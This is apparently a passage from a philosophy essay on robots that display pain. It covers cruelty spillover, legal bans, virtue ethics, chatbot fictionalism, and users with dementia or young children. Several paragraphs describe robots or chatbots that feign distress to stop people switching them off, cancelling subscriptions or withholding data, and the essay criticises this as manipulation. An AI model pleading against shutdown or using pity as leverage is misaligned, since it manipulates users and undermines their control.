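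Some evidence suggests that making machines more sympathetic can harm people. Dolan (2025), in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, reports experiments in which robots and virtual assistants with strong emotional skills seemed more human to people, who then saw other humans as less human and were more likely to mistreat them. If the same holds for pain displays, a robot's convincing whimper could lead people to treat each other worse, even if everyone is kind to the robot.

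Claims about robots in workplaces are more speculative. Robotics and Automation News (2025) quotes a Professor Gong, who says that if mistreating robots becomes normal, customers may start treating human staff the same way. This is a reasonable guess. To test Kant's claim, researchers would have to assign some people to hurt a whimpering robot repeatedly and others to handle a silent one, then compare how the two groups treated people weeks later.

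Guingrich and Graziano think that spillover occurs because seeing a machine as conscious activates the same mental patterns that people use with one another, which then affect how they treat humans. They also describe a study in which people's implicit treatment of a robot as having a mind did not correlate with whether they said it had one. Someone who regards a robot's pain as fiction, and says that the robot feels nothing, could therefore still be affected.

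### Distasteful acts and the law

Many people would find it unpleasant to see somebody torment a robot. In her 2021 paper, Sweeney sorts distasteful acts that do not directly harm anyone into three categories by how the law treats them.

| Category | Examples | Legal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| One | Talking with one's mouth full, extreme tattoos, heavy drinking | Always allowed |
| Two | Swearing, shouting, public displays of affection | Allowed up to a point, depending on the circumstances |
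| Three | Public urination, public indecency, soliciting, loitering | Always forbidden |

She says the law usually forbids such acts because they arguably cause significant indirect harm. She expects onlookers to get over a damaged robot quickly, so she thinks the case for a ban fails. She appeals to John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others.

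The third category is varied. It includes loitering, which doesn't seem to do significant harm, so a legal ban is not good evidence that an act meets Mill's standard. Sweeney does not say explicitly which category hurting robots belongs to, but the second seems to fit best. Someone who hits his own robot with a hammer in his garage bothers nobody, but doing it in front of a nursery school while the robot screams might count as disturbing the peace. Existing laws could probably deal with that, and damaging somebody else's robot is already a crime.

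One can reject a ban and still disapprove of the behaviour. Sweeney remarks that a parent may legally teach a child to destroy all her teddies in sacrificial ceremonies, but that this is not good parenting. Telling a child to stop requires much weaker evidence than justifying a law does, so a parent who only suspects that Levy is right has enough reason to do it.

Sweeney's other objection to protective rights is that they would defeat PARO's purpose, but how far they would do so depends on what the law requires. A right to be treated fully like a living animal would be absurd for a machine that needs no food. A narrow ban on torturing lifelike robots in public would hardly affect PARO, and animal cruelty laws do not usually involve routine visits to people's homes. But even a narrow law would need an exception for a confused resident who throws her PARO across the room. Sweeney's argument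 is therefore good against full animal-like rights, which few people propose, but weaker against the limited protection Darling had in mind.

### What cruelty to a robot shows about a person

Some philosophers object to cruelty to robots without predicting that it will lead to anything else. In virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express or form, pulling the legs off a robot to hear it scream could be bad because it is a cruel thing to enjoy. Sweeney's demand for causal evidence doesn't apply to the claim that cruelty expresses bad character, but it does apply to the claim that cruelty forms bad character, because that claim predicts a change in the person, even if she never harms anybody.

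Ordinary people's objections to mistreating robots seem to include worries about consequences. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants were generally against being rude to a robot that had been rude first. Their main reason was that rudeness could affect other people or the rude person. One said that people nearby would think he was not a nice person. Twelve also found the rudeness understandable to some extent, for instance because robots have no feelings.

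Robert Sparrow has argued that cruelty to a robot can show real vice, but that kindness to one does not show real virtue. One possible explanation is that virtue requires seeing a situation correctly, and a person who comforts a machine has misjudged it. Vice does not require this accuracy, since a man who shoots at a scarecrow believing it is his neighbour still shows bad character. Mark Coeckelbergh has challenged the asymmetry, asking among other things how much illusion is enough to prevent virtue. Fictionalism makes his question more pressing. A person who strokes the robot's elbow while knowing that it feels nothing has not misjudged anything, so the requirement to see the situation correctly gives no reason to deny her credit for kindness.

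Massimiliano Cappuccio and his co-authors are concerned with ownership. According to Navon, they observe that companies design social robots to resemble humans, but also to belong to them and obey them, so the robots will look more like slaves as they improve. Less humanlike robots would make poor companions, while more humanlike ones would encourage people to prefer them to other people or to spend on them resources that humans need. Cappuccio and his co-authors see no solution to this and recommend treating robots virtuously, so that people at least don't get used to being masters of something that seems human.

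It is less clear that causing pain is vicious when the victim is fictional. Novelists invent horrible deaths, actors play torturers with relish, and few people think worse of them. Sweeney mentions children who throw a skateboarder at a wall in a video game because they find it hilarious, and suggests this may be harmless slapstick. If the robot's pain is also part of a fiction, causing it may not be vicious either.

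Whether it is cruel to make a robot show pain-like behaviour seems to depend on what the person enjoys. A child may bend the robot's arm to find out at what angle the sound starts, and a technician may bend it a hundred times to test the joint. Neither is cruel, and the technician may not be imagining a creature at all. Someone else may bend it because he likes the thought of a small creature begging him to stop. He knows there is no creature, but he enjoys its imagined suffering, not the mechanism or the joke. Fictional dualism arguably makes this worse for him, because on Sweeney's model he has invented much of the victim himself, along with its fear, whereas a film's audience is given a victim ready-made.

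So the virtue argument still holds, but it justifies condemning fewer people. Observers also have little basis for judging who those people are, because the technician and the sadist make exactly the same movement. This is a further reason not to base a law on the argument.

Jordan Wales proposes that someone who feels empathy for a robot should redirect it to the real people behind its behaviour, the "unknown concrete persons" who unknowingly shaped its personality through their interactions. She can then respond warmly to the robot without treating it as a person. Wales borrows from Augustine, who taught that people should refer their joy in one another to God, who made them. Navon accepts this kind of redirection as a religious ideal but doubts that it works more widely.

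The proposal suits some machines better than others. A chatbot that writes movingly about grief learned to do so from people's writing, and some of those people were grieving. In the case of the bent arm, the person behind the whimper may be a sound engineer who was not in pain, which leaves nobody to pity unless the engineer recorded an injured animal. Wales's advice still has an advantage over toggling, because it asks people to redirect their compassion instead of getting over it. Readers of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* did something similar when they came to care about real slaves.

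### Makers who profit from pity

Toggling also helps less when someone has designed the robot to stop people from toggling at the wrong moment. Marieke Wieringa, whose participants preferred a tedious task to shaking a robot that made distressed noises, warns that companies could exploit such reactions. In heise online's *Study*, she compares emotional robots to Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s that died if their owners neglected them. A company could sell a robot that needs feeding and charge for the food. She and her colleagues want governments to regulate whether and when robots and chatbots may feign emotions. She opposes a total ban because such displays may be useful, for example in therapy.

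Privacy is at stake as well as money. MIT Media Lab's article raises the question of whether people might tell a robot they see as partly human things that they would never tell an ordinary computer. A robot could also whimper when its owner tries to cancel a subscription. This is plausible, because some people in the experiment by Horstmann and her co-authors left a robot on because it pleaded with them.

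Pain-like behaviour can manipulate people even if they don't believe the robot feels pain. A label saying "this robot feels no pain" would therefore not be an adequate remedy, because the people who best support the fictionalist account, those who wince while saying that the robot feels nothing, already know it feels no pain. Regulators would have to control when robots show distress, for instance by forbidding it when someone tries to switch the robot off, refuses to pay or declines to share data.

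Some displays would serve the public as well as the maker. heise online suggests that a little snivelling might protect delivery robots in the United States from people who kick them or knock them over. But this would still use guilt to get strangers to protect a company's property. The snivelling might also backfire, since some children seem to abuse robots to see how they react.

According to Sweeney, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks designers should avoid human-like features and make it clear that robots are tools, so that attachment to robots doesn't damage relationships between people. If the robot on the table buzzed when its arm reached the limit, instead of showing pain-like behaviour, users would learn to be careful with the joint just as quickly, and nobody could exploit their pity.

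Sweeney objects that following Bryson's advice would sacrifice the benefits of robots such as PARO. The advice also cannot prevent all attachment, because people pitied the Roomba and the mine-clearing robot, neither of which has a human-like face or voice. But Bryson's case is stronger against pain displays than against charm in general. PARO can comfort someone by appearing to enjoy being stroked, and it is harder to think of a benefit that requires it to appear to suffer. A sensible rule might allow feigned pain only where the display itself is useful, such as in a robot patient for training nurses.

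Philosophers who treat chatbots as fiction have tended not to worry much about such dangers because, on their account, users are not confused about what they are talking to. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, accept that the comparison with interactive fiction is illuminating but argue that it does not resolve the ethical concerns. They list four that critics have raised: emotional dependency, exploitation, loss of autonomy and delusion.

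Fictionalism offers a direct answer only to the last of these. Someone can know that a character is invented and still depend on it, as the Replika users seem to have done when they grieved over changes to their chatbots. Players who know they are playing a game aren't thereby protected from the company that sets its prices. Novels and films can exploit people's feelings too, but a novelist writes the same scene for every reader, while a company can adjust a chatbot's pleas to whatever has worked on a particular user. A fictionalist could correctly reply that these are complaints about business practices and not about make-believe, but this means that knowing something is fiction doesn't by itself protect users.

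### Users who do not see a fiction

Several of these arguments change for people who believe the robot is in pain, as some young children and some people with dementia may. Sweeney plays down onlookers' distress by comparing it to watching a staged fight. But for a care-home resident who thinks a robotic cat is real, seeing somebody kick it is like seeing a real fight. She can't remind herself that the cat is only a robot, and her distress may last as long as it would over a living pet. Her carers therefore have a strong reason to stop people from kicking it, for her sake, not the robot's.

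The difference that Sweeney finds between robots and animals also mostly disappears when a child believes that a robot feels pain and hits it anyway. That is much closer to hitting a dog, and if cruelty to animals can harden people, there is no obvious reason why hitting the robot could not. The child also shows more willingness to cause suffering than an adult who is sure that the robot isn't suffering. Gizmodo's article suggests teaching children to be equally considerate towards pets and lifelike robots while they cannot fully grasp the difference. That seems wise, and people can accept it without deciding what robots deserve.

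Reminders are a poor safeguard for these users. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* raises the possibility that a robot's benefits depend on the illusions that worry its critics. If so, correcting a resident's mistake could also take away her comfort. Carers already face such choices without robots. One man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye told her that he was going shopping, so that she would expect him back soon. People who defend such lies judge each one by whether it respects the person's dignity and spares her distress.

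A manufacturer cannot make that judgement for each resident when it programs a robot to cry. A purr that makes a resident think the robot cat is content may do her good, but a whimper that makes her think it is hungry or hurt gives her something to worry about, possibly at night, when no carer is there to reassure her. If the cat stops whimpering only when she buys an upgrade, she is paying to end pain that she thinks is real, and her family may not find out about the purchase until they see the bill.
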